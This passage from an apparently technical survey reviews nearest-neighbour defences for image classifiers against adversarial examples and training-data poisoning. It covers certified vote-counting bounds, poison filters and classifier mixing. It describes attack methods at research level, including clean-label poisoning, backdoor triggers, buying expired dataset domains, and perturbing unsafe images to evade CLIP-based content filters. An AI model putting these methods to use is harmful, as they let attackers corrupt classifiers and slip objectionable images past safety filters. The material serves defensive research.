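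Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence can still work if the collection stays secret, because few attackers could assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), however, describes the defence as ineffective once the attacker knows about either the search or the collection.

There is reason to side with the review, because both attacks had obvious weaknesses. They took only ten steps and never updated the list of neighbours as the image changed. Pushing an image away from its original neighbours also doesn't move it towards any particular class. An attacker who wants a cat image to have dogs as neighbours can instead aim for typical dog features, and can estimate these roughly from any collection of dog photographs.

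### A better attack on all three designs

Sitawarin and Wagner returned to the question in 2020 with an attack that corrects such weaknesses. To fool a neighbour vote, it looks for a change v that solves

minimise Σᵢ max( wᵢ · (‖f(xᵢ) − f(x + v)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 ) + c · ‖v‖²

The xᵢ are training examples that guide the attack. Half belong to one wrong class and have wᵢ = 1, and the other half belong to the right class and have wᵢ = −1. The threshold η is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and Δ is a tiny gap that prevents ties. A wrong-class example adds to the sum until it is close enough to vote, and a right-class example does so until it is too far away to vote. The last term keeps the change small.

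Their earlier attack on DkNN chose its guides and threshold once. The new attack updates them every few steps, because the nearest neighbours change as the image moves. It also runs from several starting points, including real images of other classes, so that it cannot get stuck where the gradient gives no direction.

An exact search for 1-NN on raw images of 3s and 5s found that the smallest possible change averaged 2.48. The new attack averaged 2.75 and the old one 3.43, so the new attack overstates 1-NN's robustness by about 11%, compared with 39% for the old one.

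They then attacked two versions of each hybrid, one with an ordinary network and one with an adversarially trained network, on 100 correctly classified MNIST digits. They again ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the networks alone.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Change needed, old attack | Change needed, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network alone | 98.8% | – | 1.40 (Carlini–Wagner) |
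| Adversarially trained network alone | 96.5% | – | 2.83 (Carlini–Wagner) |
| k-NN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| One layer, ordinary network | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| One layer, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Design of Dubey and colleagues, ordinary network | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
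| Design of Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

On an ordinary network, DkNN kept a modest advantage over the network alone, and the single-layer design kept a very small one. The design of Dubey and colleagues was easier to fool than the network alone. On an adversarially trained network, it took smaller changes to fool any of the three designs than to fool the network alone, although the single-layer design had seemed to improve on adversarial training under the old attack.

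The neighbour step may still add some clean accuracy. The single-layer design on adversarially trained features classified 98.7% of clean digits correctly, 2.2 points more than the network alone, although a smaller change was enough to fool it. But adversarial training can also exchange robustness for clean accuracy without a neighbour step. Sitawarin and Wagner trained the network against ℓ2 changes of up to 3, and training it against smaller changes would probably have made it more accurate on clean digits and less robust. Comparing the hybrid with a network of equal clean accuracy would show whether the neighbour step has any further benefit.

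Sitawarin and Wagner did not test the autoencoder with the new attack, so its figure of 3.07 is probably too high. The figure for raw pixels had been about the same, and it fell by a third under the new attack, although that test used 5 neighbours instead of 75.

They did not retest CIFAR-10 either, where neighbour search had seemed to raise the change needed to fool the classifier from 1.24 to 2.30. On MNIST, the better attack lowered this figure by 22% for the same design. The same reduction on CIFAR-10 would leave 1.80, still well above 1.24. But the MNIST result is a poor guide to photographs, so the CIFAR-10 gain is neither confirmed nor refuted. A first check that takes little compute would be to test the hybrid on adversarial examples made for the network alone.

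The MNIST test also took its neighbours from the ordinary training set, so it did not test what was new in Dubey and colleagues' design. Sitawarin and Wagner accept that the design might do better on ImageNet.

### Averaging a network's output with its neighbours'

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, keeps the network's own prediction and adds a little of its neighbours'. The output is

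0.88 × (network's output for the input) + 0.12 × (average output for its 3 nearest training examples)

The idea is that a network's decision boundaries run through regions with few training examples, where a handful of images can bend them. Averaging should smooth these bends without changing other predictions. Averaging raised clean accuracy slightly in most tests, by 0.8 points for one CIFAR-10 network.

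The gains under attack were also small. That network's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.7% to 26.1%, and the largest gain for any network was 4 points, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 0.99% to 1.19% for a network with 73.3% clean accuracy.

The test was almost certainly not adaptive. Schneider used two standard attacks with a software library's default settings and describes no attack that takes the neighbours into account. Both attacks aimed at one fixed wrong class per image, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. That may be why an ordinary network still classified almost a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

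An adaptive attack would hardly need to consider the neighbours. Suppose the outputs are probabilities and all three neighbours give the right class a probability of 1. The neighbours can reverse a wrong prediction only if its lead over the right class is below 0.12/0.88, or about 14 percentage points. An attacker who gives the wrong class a larger lead succeeds whatever the neighbours are. The ImageNet version gives the neighbours a weight of 0.06, so a lead of 6.4 points is enough. The small gains probably come from attacks that stopped just past the network's decision boundary.

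### Robust encoders for similarity search

Neighbour search over features is now common for a different purpose, finding images that resemble a given one. The features usually come from a large general-purpose network called an encoder. Two well-known encoders are CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, and DINO, trained on images alone.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made both encoders more robust with a short round of adversarial training that needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, it minimises

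max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + v)‖²

The new encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the same features as the old encoder gave the clean image. This training has the same aim as a small Lipschitz factor, but it provides no guarantee.

One test used a filter for pornographic images. The filter stores 1,500 images, 500 each of safe, unsafe and borderline ones, and gives a new image the class of its nearest neighbour. The attacker knows the encoder but not the stored images. To disguise an unsafe image, the attacker takes 16 other safe images and changes each pixel value of the unsafe image by at most 8/255 to move its features towards theirs.

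| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, no attack | Unsafe images detected, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| Robust DINO | 84.4% | 67.1% |

The result for ordinary CLIP is strong evidence against relying on a secret collection. Sixteen images of the right kind were enough to get around the search, even though none was in the collection. Dubey and colleagues had suggested that an attacker would struggle to pass off an objectionable image as harmless, because most of the errors they saw confused similar classes, such as golden retrievers and labradors. Here the attack passed off 89% of the unsafe images as harmless. However, the collection was much smaller than theirs, and a larger one might make the attack somewhat less successful.

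The robustness in this test comes from the encoder, since the stored images and the search were the same in every row. Croce and colleagues did not train an ordinary classifier on the robust features for comparison, so the test cannot show whether the neighbour step increases or reduces robustness. The advantage of the neighbour step is that it needs only 1,500 labelled images and no further training.

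The 75.0% is an upper limit, and an attacker who also knew the stored images might do much better. Knowing more about the system made a large difference when Croce and colleagues attacked the filter used to clean LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. The filter is a small trained classifier on top of CLIP. It still caught 28.2% of unsafe images when the attacker knew only the encoder, but none when the attacker also knew the classifier.

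Croce and colleagues did check for gradient masking on a related task, judging which of two images looks more like a third. Robust CLIP matched people's choices 90.6% of the time, and 74.3% of the time when an attacker could change the third image by up to 4/255. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 50 made no difference, and Square Attack found no further errors. Ordinary CLIP matched people's choices 87.2% of the time without an attack and never under attack, so the robust features were better on this task in both conditions. When the same encoders were used to classify images by matching them to written class names, the robust ones were less accurate on clean images, as is usual for robust models.

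## Neighbour voting against poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot change the input to a classifier may still be able to poison its training data by adding, removing or altering examples. Neighbour voting has an advantage here because one tampered example can change at most one of the k votes. Counting the votes therefore gives a robustness guarantee, with no assumption about how the attacker works.

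### What a poisoning attacker can do

Many training sets come from the open web, and some are only lists of web addresses. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on one such list, LAION-400M, which covers about 400 million captioned images. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of them, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains on the list.

The crudest attack mislabels training images. A clean-label attack keeps the right labels and changes the images slightly, which makes it hard to spot. In a test that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. Some attackers want a single test image misclassified. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier output a label they chose whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a white square in one corner.

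### Counting the votes

Suppose that k is 101 and that an input's neighbours are 70 cats and 31 dogs. The attacker doesn't change the input, so its distances to the untouched training examples stay the same. If the attacker adds an example next to the input, the new example replaces the farthest of the 101 neighbours in the vote. If the attacker removes a neighbour, the 102nd closest example takes its place. Altering an example also replaces at most one voter.

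The worst single change turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog". After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 50 and the output is still "cat". A twentieth could make it 50 to 51. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove the general rule. If the leading label has s₁ votes and the runner-up has s₂, no attack changes the output as long as the number of tampered examples is at most

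⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. Here the lead is 39, half of it rounds up to 20, and the limit is 19.

This limit is exact if the attacker can relabel examples, since relabelling 20 of the 70 cats would succeed. It can be too cautious if the attacker can only add examples, because each new dog may push out a neighbour that was already a dog. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that earlier methods left a case undecided whenever the proof failed. Their method also searches for a poisoning that works, and for most test inputs it either proves the prediction robust or finds such a poisoning.

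The guarantee does not cover altered test inputs, because altering an input changes its distance to every training example and can replace all 101 neighbours at once. Sitawarin and Wagner made DkNN misclassify inputs this way, although it counted 75 votes at every layer.

### What a large k costs

1-NN has no protection against poisoning, because one wrongly labelled example next to the input can change its output. For k-NN to withstand 1,000 tampered examples, the winning class must lead by at least 2,001 votes, so k must be at least 2,001 even if all the neighbours agree.

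A larger k gives votes to examples that resemble the input less. A class with only 50 training examples can never win a two-class vote with k = 101, however good the features are. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k gave higher clean accuracy but made the guaranteed accuracy fall faster as the number of tampered examples grew. Their usual setting was k = 5,000, which is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and the number of images in each class.

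### Neighbours against ensembles of networks

Voting can also protect neural networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA) splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Bagging does the same with random samples that may overlap. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) notes that such a vote can withstand at most half as many tampered examples as there are classifiers. Using more classifiers therefore gives more protection, but each one trains on less data and makes more mistakes.

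Jia and colleagues compared these methods with k-NN and with radius voting, in which every training example within a fixed distance of the input gets a vote. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method provably classifies correctly whatever the attacker does to a given number of training examples. For features they used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of an image. HOG is a fixed formula that isn't learned from data, so poisoned training examples can't change how it computes features.

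With 1,000 tampered examples on MNIST, the certified accuracy of radius voting was 22.9 points higher than that of bagging and 40.8 points higher than that of DPA. DPA's certified accuracy must have been zero, because it could guarantee nothing beyond 624 alterations. It used 2,500 classifiers, and altering one example can corrupt two of them, since the altered version may land in a different part of the training set. Radius voting must therefore have had a certified accuracy of 40.8%, and bagging 17.9%.

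These figures are low for handwritten digits, although the attacker controls one training example in 60. The comparison also depends on the kind of tampering. If the attacker could only add examples, each one would spoil one DPA classifier, and DPA could then certify some inputs against up to 1,249 added examples.

Part of the advantage comes from certifying several test inputs together. Suppose radius voting labels one input "cat" and another "dog", each with a lead of 10 votes, and the attacker may alter six training examples. Considered separately, neither input is safe, because a lead of 10 withstands at most four alterations. But altering an example amounts to removing it and adding another. In the worst case, the six added examples count against both inputs and cut both leads to 4. To overturn both votes, the attacker must then remove at least four "cat" examples and four "dog" examples,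 but six alterations remove only six. At least one input keeps its label, so the certified accuracy for the pair is 50% instead of zero.

This joint method added 15.1 points on MNIST with 1,000 tampered examples. It does not work for k-NN, where each added example also pushes out an existing neighbour and so can make several inputs lose a vote.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) explain the advantage of neighbour voting differently. They point out that the advantage appears when the required clean accuracy is low, and Jia and colleagues had tuned the other methods to match the clean accuracy of k-NN with k = 5,000. When Wang, Levine and Feizi replaced DPA's networks with radius voting on the same HOG features, DPA became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour methods on CIFAR-10. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from features that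 work with very few examples.

They conjecture more generally that if the best possible method needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the best method needs 500 examples and the training set has 50,000 images, the limit would be around 100, ignoring constants. They prove the conjecture for several simple kinds of data, including classes that form round Gaussian clouds.

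### Certificates with pretrained encoders

Better features help neighbour voting. Jia and colleagues report that replacing HOG features with CLIP features raised the certified accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 by 43.0 points with 500 tampered examples.

With a good encoder, a user may need only a handful of labelled images per class, so even a few poisoned ones matter a great deal. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) replaces the vote with a trimmed average. For each class, it measures the distance from the input to each of the class's examples, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the lowest average. If a class has ten examples and only the middle two distances count, an attacker can move four examples as far away as possible and the middle two distances will still belong to untouched examples.

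*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adds a second source of evidence, the distance between the image and a caption such as "A photo of a cat". The table shows the paper's results for this method, LeFCert, on small photographs in five classes, with ten labelled examples per class and CLIP features.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 tampered example | Certified, 3 tampered | Certified, 5 tampered |
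|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |

The test used only 50 images, so each one counts for two percentage points and small differences mean little. LeFCert's lead over the other methods is large enough to be real. But the attacker in this test cannot tamper with the captions. A classifier that compared each image with the captions alone would use no labelled examples, so poisoning those examples could not affect it. The comparison leaves out this baseline, which would show how much the trimmed distances contribute.

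All four methods fail at five tampered examples because these can make up half of a class. Lai and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming the attacker changes each image by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 distance and by adding random noise, which limits how far each image's features can move. Their version certified 48% of test images against seven tampered examples on a set of larger photographs.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) continues work on the rival approach, using full knowledge of the networks in a partition ensemble to calculate how much harm wrong labels can do.

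### Removing poisoned images before training

Neighbours can also protect an ordinary network by cleaning its training set. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compute the features of every training image with a network trained on clean data. They delete each image whose label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, then train the final classifier on the rest. This method differs from DkNN, which has a similar name but uses neighbours to classify new inputs.

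They tested it on two clean-label attacks. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of an aeroplane classified as a frog. The feature-collision attack starts from a frog photograph x₀ and solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − x₀‖²

where f gives the features, t is the aeroplane photograph and β is a weight. The result x still looks like a frog, but its features are close to those of the aeroplane. A network trained on several such frogs shifts its boundary to include them, and the aeroplane ends up on the frog side. The convex-polytope attack surrounds the aeroplane's features with poisoned frogs, which works better when the attacker does not know the victim's network.

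In both cases the poisoned frogs lie among aeroplanes in feature space, so their labels disagree with their neighbours'. With n poisoned images, the number of neighbours, k, should be more than 2n so that the poisoned images cannot form a majority. The table compares the neighbour filter with two other filters on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images lost | Convex polytope: poisons removed | Clean images lost |
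|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Neighbour filtering stopped all the sets of poisons, every one of which had worked without a filter. The filter did worse when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, because there were too few genuine neighbours to outvote the poisons. Duplicating the smaller class's images fixed this.

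### Attacks that get past the filter

In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) tested the rule for choosing k against a stronger attack, which places the target near the centre of the poisoned images' features instead of near the edge. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the victim's training set had 500 images, 50 per class.

| Neighbours used by the filter | 5 poisoned images | 10 poisoned images |
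|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 18 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

The attack stops working once k reaches about twice the number of poisoned images, as Peri and colleagues predicted. But Aghakhani and colleagues did not design the attack to evade the filter. They observed that most poisoned images went undetected when these outnumbered the genuine images of the target's class. The filter also did worse when the target belonged to none of the classes, since no group of genuine images surrounded it.

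Other attacks avoid the pattern the filter detects. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) plots the features of images poisoned by gradient matching, an attack that imitates the effect mislabelling the target would have on training. The poisoned images lie on the opposite side of their own class from the target, where their neighbours may well share their label. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) had already presented three attacks designed to get past data-cleaning filters, including nearest-neighbour filters.

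The most recent filters use more information. Han and colleagues' filter starts with a few training images that an expert has labelled clean or poisoned. These images vote on whether each remaining image is poisoned, with weight e^(τ × similarity), where τ is learned. With τ = 10, an image with similarity 0.9 to a known poison and 0.7 to a clean image gets an 88% vote for "poisoned". The filter found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in every test of attacks without triggers, including gradient matching, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

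Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence, in *TraceGuard*. Their filter for captioned images checks, among other things, whether images that look alike have similar captions. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Some adaptive attacks evaded detection, and the filter also deleted examples from collections that contained no poison. None of these filters comes with a proof, unlike the vote-counting certificate.

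### Features learned from poisoned data

Both the certificates and the filters depend on features that the attacker has not influenced. If the network that computes the features is trained on the poisoned data, a single tampered example can shift the features of every image and so change any number of votes. The limit of 19 in the cat-and-dog example would then no longer hold.

Jia and colleagues used HOG for this reason, and they state that their CLIP results assume a clean encoder, which is a strong assumption for a network trained on 400 million captioned images. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests defences against BadEncoder, DRUPE and CorruptEncoder, three known attacks that plant backdoors in pretrained encoders. Han and colleagues reduce the risk by training their own feature network on CIFAR-100, a separate set of 60,000 labelled photographs that is far easier to check than CLIP's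 training data.

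## Mixing a nearest-neighbour classifier with an accurate network

Most of the hybrids described so far searched for neighbours among a network's features, so an attacker who could move the features could also change the neighbours. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, instead ran 1-NN on the raw input and used its output to correct the score of an accurate but fragile network. Later versions still paired an accurate classifier with a robust one, but replaced 1-NN with an adversarially trained network.

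### Correcting a network's score

The method began as a fix for randomised smoothing. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that averaging over random noise can't help a linear classifier. With two classes, such a classifier computes a score g(x) = a·x + b and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The noise averages out to zero, so the average score equals the original score and the boundary doesn't move. Smoothing does affect a classifier with a curved boundary, but heavy enough noise makes it give the same output for every input.

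Anderson and Sojoudi instead shift each input towards its true class. If the shift can have a length of at most γ, the best one changes a linear score by γ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the gradient. Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so 1-NN supplies a guess. The corrected score is

g(x) + γ · h(x) · ‖∇g(x)‖

where h(x) is +1 or −1, the output of 1-NN. For protection against ℓ2 changes, ‖∇g(x)‖ is the ordinary length of the gradient. For ℓ∞ changes, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

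Suppose γ is 0.5 and the gradient has length 2, so the correction is always +1 or −1. An attack pushes the score of an input of class +1 from +1.0 to −0.6. If 1-NN still outputs +1, the corrected score is +0.4 and the prediction is right again. But if the network gives an unaltered input of class +1 a score of +0.7 and 1-NN outputs −1, the corrected score is −0.3 and the prediction becomes wrong.

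With a linear score, an attacker needs a change of length 0.5 to bring +1.0 down to zero. The correction raises the required length to 1.0, an increase of exactly γ, as long as 1-NN is right and its output stays the same. Where 1-NN and the network disagree, the boundary may move closer to the input. Anderson and Sojoudi accept this loss because no boundary can be far from every point at once. A larger γ gives 1-NN more influence, and as γ grows without limit, the output becomes that of 1-NN.

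The method comes with a certificate. An attacker can change the output only by bringing the corrected score to zero or changing the output of 1-NN, so the certificate computes a safe distance for each and takes the smaller. For 1-NN under ℓ2 changes, the safe distance is the distance from the input to the nearest bisector between the closest stored example and a stored example of the other class.

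For a deep network, the safe distance also depends on how quickly the gradient can change. In the example, if the gradient can change by up to 4 per unit of distance, the formula certifies the network's part up to 0.37 with the correction and 0.31 without it. This gain is much smaller than in the linear case. The correction also shrinks wherever the score is nearly flat. If an attacker finds an input with a score of −0.6 and a gradient of length 0.2, the correction is only 0.1 and the prediction stays wrong.

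### The two-class experiments

Anderson and Sojoudi first tried the method on points arranged in spirals, using it to correct a linear SVM. Clean accuracy and average certified radius both rose. But 1-NN separates spirals far better than a straight line does, so almost any method that used 1-NN would have helped.

The second test was to distinguish the digit 8 from all other digits in MNIST. It used a small convolutional network and a 1-NN classifier with only ten stored images. Anderson and Sojoudi attacked with ten steps of PGD at ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1. Randomised smoothing helped at low noise levels, but with more noise its accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance level. The corrected network levelled off at the accuracy of 1-NN instead. With γ = 10, it also lost accuracy more slowly than randomised smoothing as the attack radius rose to 3.

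The attacks targeted only the network, and Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that this may explain part of 1-NN's apparent robustness. An adaptive attack would also push the image towards a stored image of the wrong class. They did not test one, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower. They reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was generally lower and attacks did more damage.

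### Why a second network replaced the neighbours

In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) set out to extend the method to more than two classes. If each class's score is corrected separately, a class with a steep gradient can win even when both classifiers give it a low score. Suppose γ = 1, the network and the second classifier give "dog" scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and the gradient for "dog" has length 10. The corrected score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.1. If "cat" has scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and a gradient of length 1, its corrected score is 1.5. Dividing each corrected score by 1 + γ‖∇g‖ turns it into a weighted average, which gives 0.19 for "dog" and 0.75 for "cat".

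A more serious problem was the low accuracy of k-NN, which is only around 35% on clean images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Once an attacker has made the accurate network confidently wrong, the mix depends on k-NN, so it could hardly do better than that under a strong attack. Even an early adversarially trained network exceeded that accuracy by itself. Two-class tests like those of Hagai and Weiss make this weakness easy to miss, because 1-NN is far more accurate with only two classes.

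Bai and colleagues therefore replaced k-NN with a robust network. Their argument applies to k-NN on raw pixels. k-NN is far more accurate on robust features, as in Sitawarin and Wagner's design, but that design already contains a robust network.

Bai and colleagues next dropped the gradient term. They compared four ways to weight the two networks, and a constant weight worked better than the three that used the length of a gradient. They explain that for a highly curved network, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how much the output can change nearby.

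### Mixing probabilities

What remained was a weighted average. Let g now be the accurate network and h the robust one, and let gᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x) be the probabilities they give to class i. The mix gives class i the probability

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

and outputs the class with the highest value. The weight α equals γ/(1 + γ), so γ = 4 corresponds to α = 0.8.

This rule has a simple certificate that assumes nothing about the accurate network. In the worst case, an attack makes that network give a wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class a probability of 0. This contributes −(1 − α) to the right class's lead in the mix. If the robust network still gives the right class a lead of m over every other class, it contributes αm. The right class stays ahead, or at worst ties, as long as

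αm ≥ 1 − α, or m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25. Suppose that under attack it gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, while the accurate network gives "dog" 1. "Cat" wins because the mix gives it 0.48 and gives "dog" 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.35, its lead is only 0.20, and "dog" wins by 0.48 to 0.44.

At α = 0.5 the required lead is 1, the largest possible, and below 0.5 the certificate covers no inputs. Schneider's averaging gave the neighbours a weight of only 0.12, far below that limit.

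The bound also explains why Bai and colleagues average probabilities rather than logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes probabilities. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits the harm a fooled network can do. Logits are unbounded, so one extreme value could outweigh the robust network whatever α is.

To certify the mix against a given change to the image, one also needs proof that the robust network keeps its lead. If each of its class probabilities changes by at most L per unit of distance, a lead of m on the unaltered image guarantees the mix's output up to a distance of

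( m − (1 − α)/α ) / (2L)

With m = 0.75, L = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the certified distance is 0.5. The robust network alone would have a certified distance of 0.75, so mixing reduces it by a third.

Mixing should also be compared with training a single network that is less robust but more accurate. Bai and colleagues did this for certified robustness on CIFAR-10. They mixed a network with 97.25% clean accuracy and a network made robust by randomised smoothing, then compared the mix with a second smoothed network that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy as the mix. With the formula above, the mix certified more images than the second network at large ℓ2 radii and fewer at small ones. A tighter certificate designed for randomised smoothing improved the results for both, but the single network gained more, and the advantage of mixing largely disappeared. Bai and colleagues suggest that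 smoothed networks are often right by only a small lead, which the mix can't use.

### Why the size of the lead matters

Adversarially trained networks suit mixing better because the gap between their highest and second-highest class probabilities is usually large when they are right and smaller when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one adversarially trained. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD.

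| Network | Clean images, right | Clean images, wrong | Attacked images, right | Attacked images, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (95.28% clean accuracy) | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust (83.53% clean accuracy) | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The robust network's average lead is 0.768 on attacked images that it classifies correctly, which is often enough to outweigh a fooled accurate network. On clean images that it misclassifies, its average lead is only 0.434, while the accurate network is usually right with a lead of almost 1. The accurate network can therefore correct many of these errors even though its weight is less than half.

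The choice of α determines how many of the robust network's clean errors the accurate network can correct. At α = 0.8, the accurate network can overturn a lead of at most 0.25. The robust network's median lead on its clean errors is 0.378, so more than half of them remain. At α = 0.6, the limit rises to 0.67, and the accurate network could correct many more. The median lead on correctly classified attacked images is 0.933, so most of those images should still be classified correctly. But some have leads between 0.25 and 0.67, and an attacker may now be able to get them misclassified.

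Bai and colleagues then attacked the mix directly, using the gradient through both networks. As α passed 0.5, accuracy under attack rose from near zero to over 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's accuracy when attacked alone. Clean accuracy fell only slowly as α rose above 0.5. For α above 0.55, this attack lowered accuracy at least as much as attacks transferred from either network, so there was no sign of gradient masking.

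Mixing two TRADES networks, one trained with β = 0 and one with β = 6, also gave a better balance than training a new network with β between those values. But it only matched another variant of adversarial training, which gives each training image its own attack radius and had 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under PGD. The mix's practical advantage is that its owner can change α at any time without retraining.

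### A third network that sets the weight

A fixed α is a compromise, because the accurate network is better on clean images and the robust network is better on most attacked images. In adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues train a third network, the mixing network, to choose α for each image. Its inputs are features from two layers of each of the original networks, which stay unchanged.

They prove that if the regions an attacker can reach from images of different classes never overlap, some choice of weights makes the mix right whenever either network is right. This is little evidence that a network can learn those weights, because the proof uses the true label to decide which network to follow. When the networks disagree and one is right, knowing which to trust amounts to knowing the label.

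In practice, the mixing network has to recognise attacked images, and such detectors have a poor record. Bai and colleagues based theirs on an earlier detector whose success rate had fallen almost to zero under an attack on the classifier and detector together. They mainly addressed this by training on more varied attacks, with random radii, random numbers of steps and an extra term meant to lower α and so shift the weight to the fragile network.

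One robust network classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.55% of attacked test images. A mixing network that learned only from the mix's errors on training images would therefore give the robust network too much weight. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues added a second training signal that indicates which network to prefer, depending on whether and how the image was attacked.

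They tested the design with four attacks of increasing strength: PGD without the mixing network's gradient, PGD with it, AutoAttack with the full gradient, and AutoAttack with an added component that tries to lower α. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The accurate network in this test had 91.38% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack, and the robust one had 69.17% and 36.98%.

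| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD, partial gradient | PGD, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, partial gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, full gradient | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| The two PGD attacks in AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

A mixing network trained on the weakest attack performed very well against it, but the mix lost more than 16 points under AutoAttack. The robust network alone lost only about 4 points between PGD and AutoAttack, so most of the drop came from the mixing network failing on unfamiliar attacks. Training on stronger attacks reduced the problem but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. The component that lowers α made almost no difference, which is encouraging, but an attack unlike any in training might still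 reduce accuracy more.

Setting a minimum for α would limit that risk. If the mixing network cannot output an α below 0.8, the certificate applies whatever an attacker does to that network, and every image on which the robust network keeps a lead of at least 0.25 is safe. The mix would then correct fewer errors on clean images.

The best-known result uses a stronger robust network, with 75.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 42.67% under AutoAttack. Mixing it with the same accurate network raised clean accuracy by about 10 points, to 85.21%, and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 4 points, to 38.72%. The Square attack changed very few further predictions, which suggests little gradient masking. Bai and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark in which a mix resisted types of attack absent from training better than its robust network did alone.

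### MixedNUTS

The certificate depends only on the size of the robust network's lead, so another way to improve the mix is to change the leads without retraining anything. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, and drops the mixing network.

They first set the probability of the accurate network's top class to 1 and every other class to 0. This does little harm under attack, when the network usually gives a wrong class a probability near 1 anyway, and it gives the network full influence on clean images. The mix then outputs the accurate network's class unless the robust network's probability for another class exceeds its probability for that class by more than (1 − α)/α.

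Next they reshape the robust network's logits. They rescale the logits of each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, then compute

new logit = s · clamp(z + c)^p

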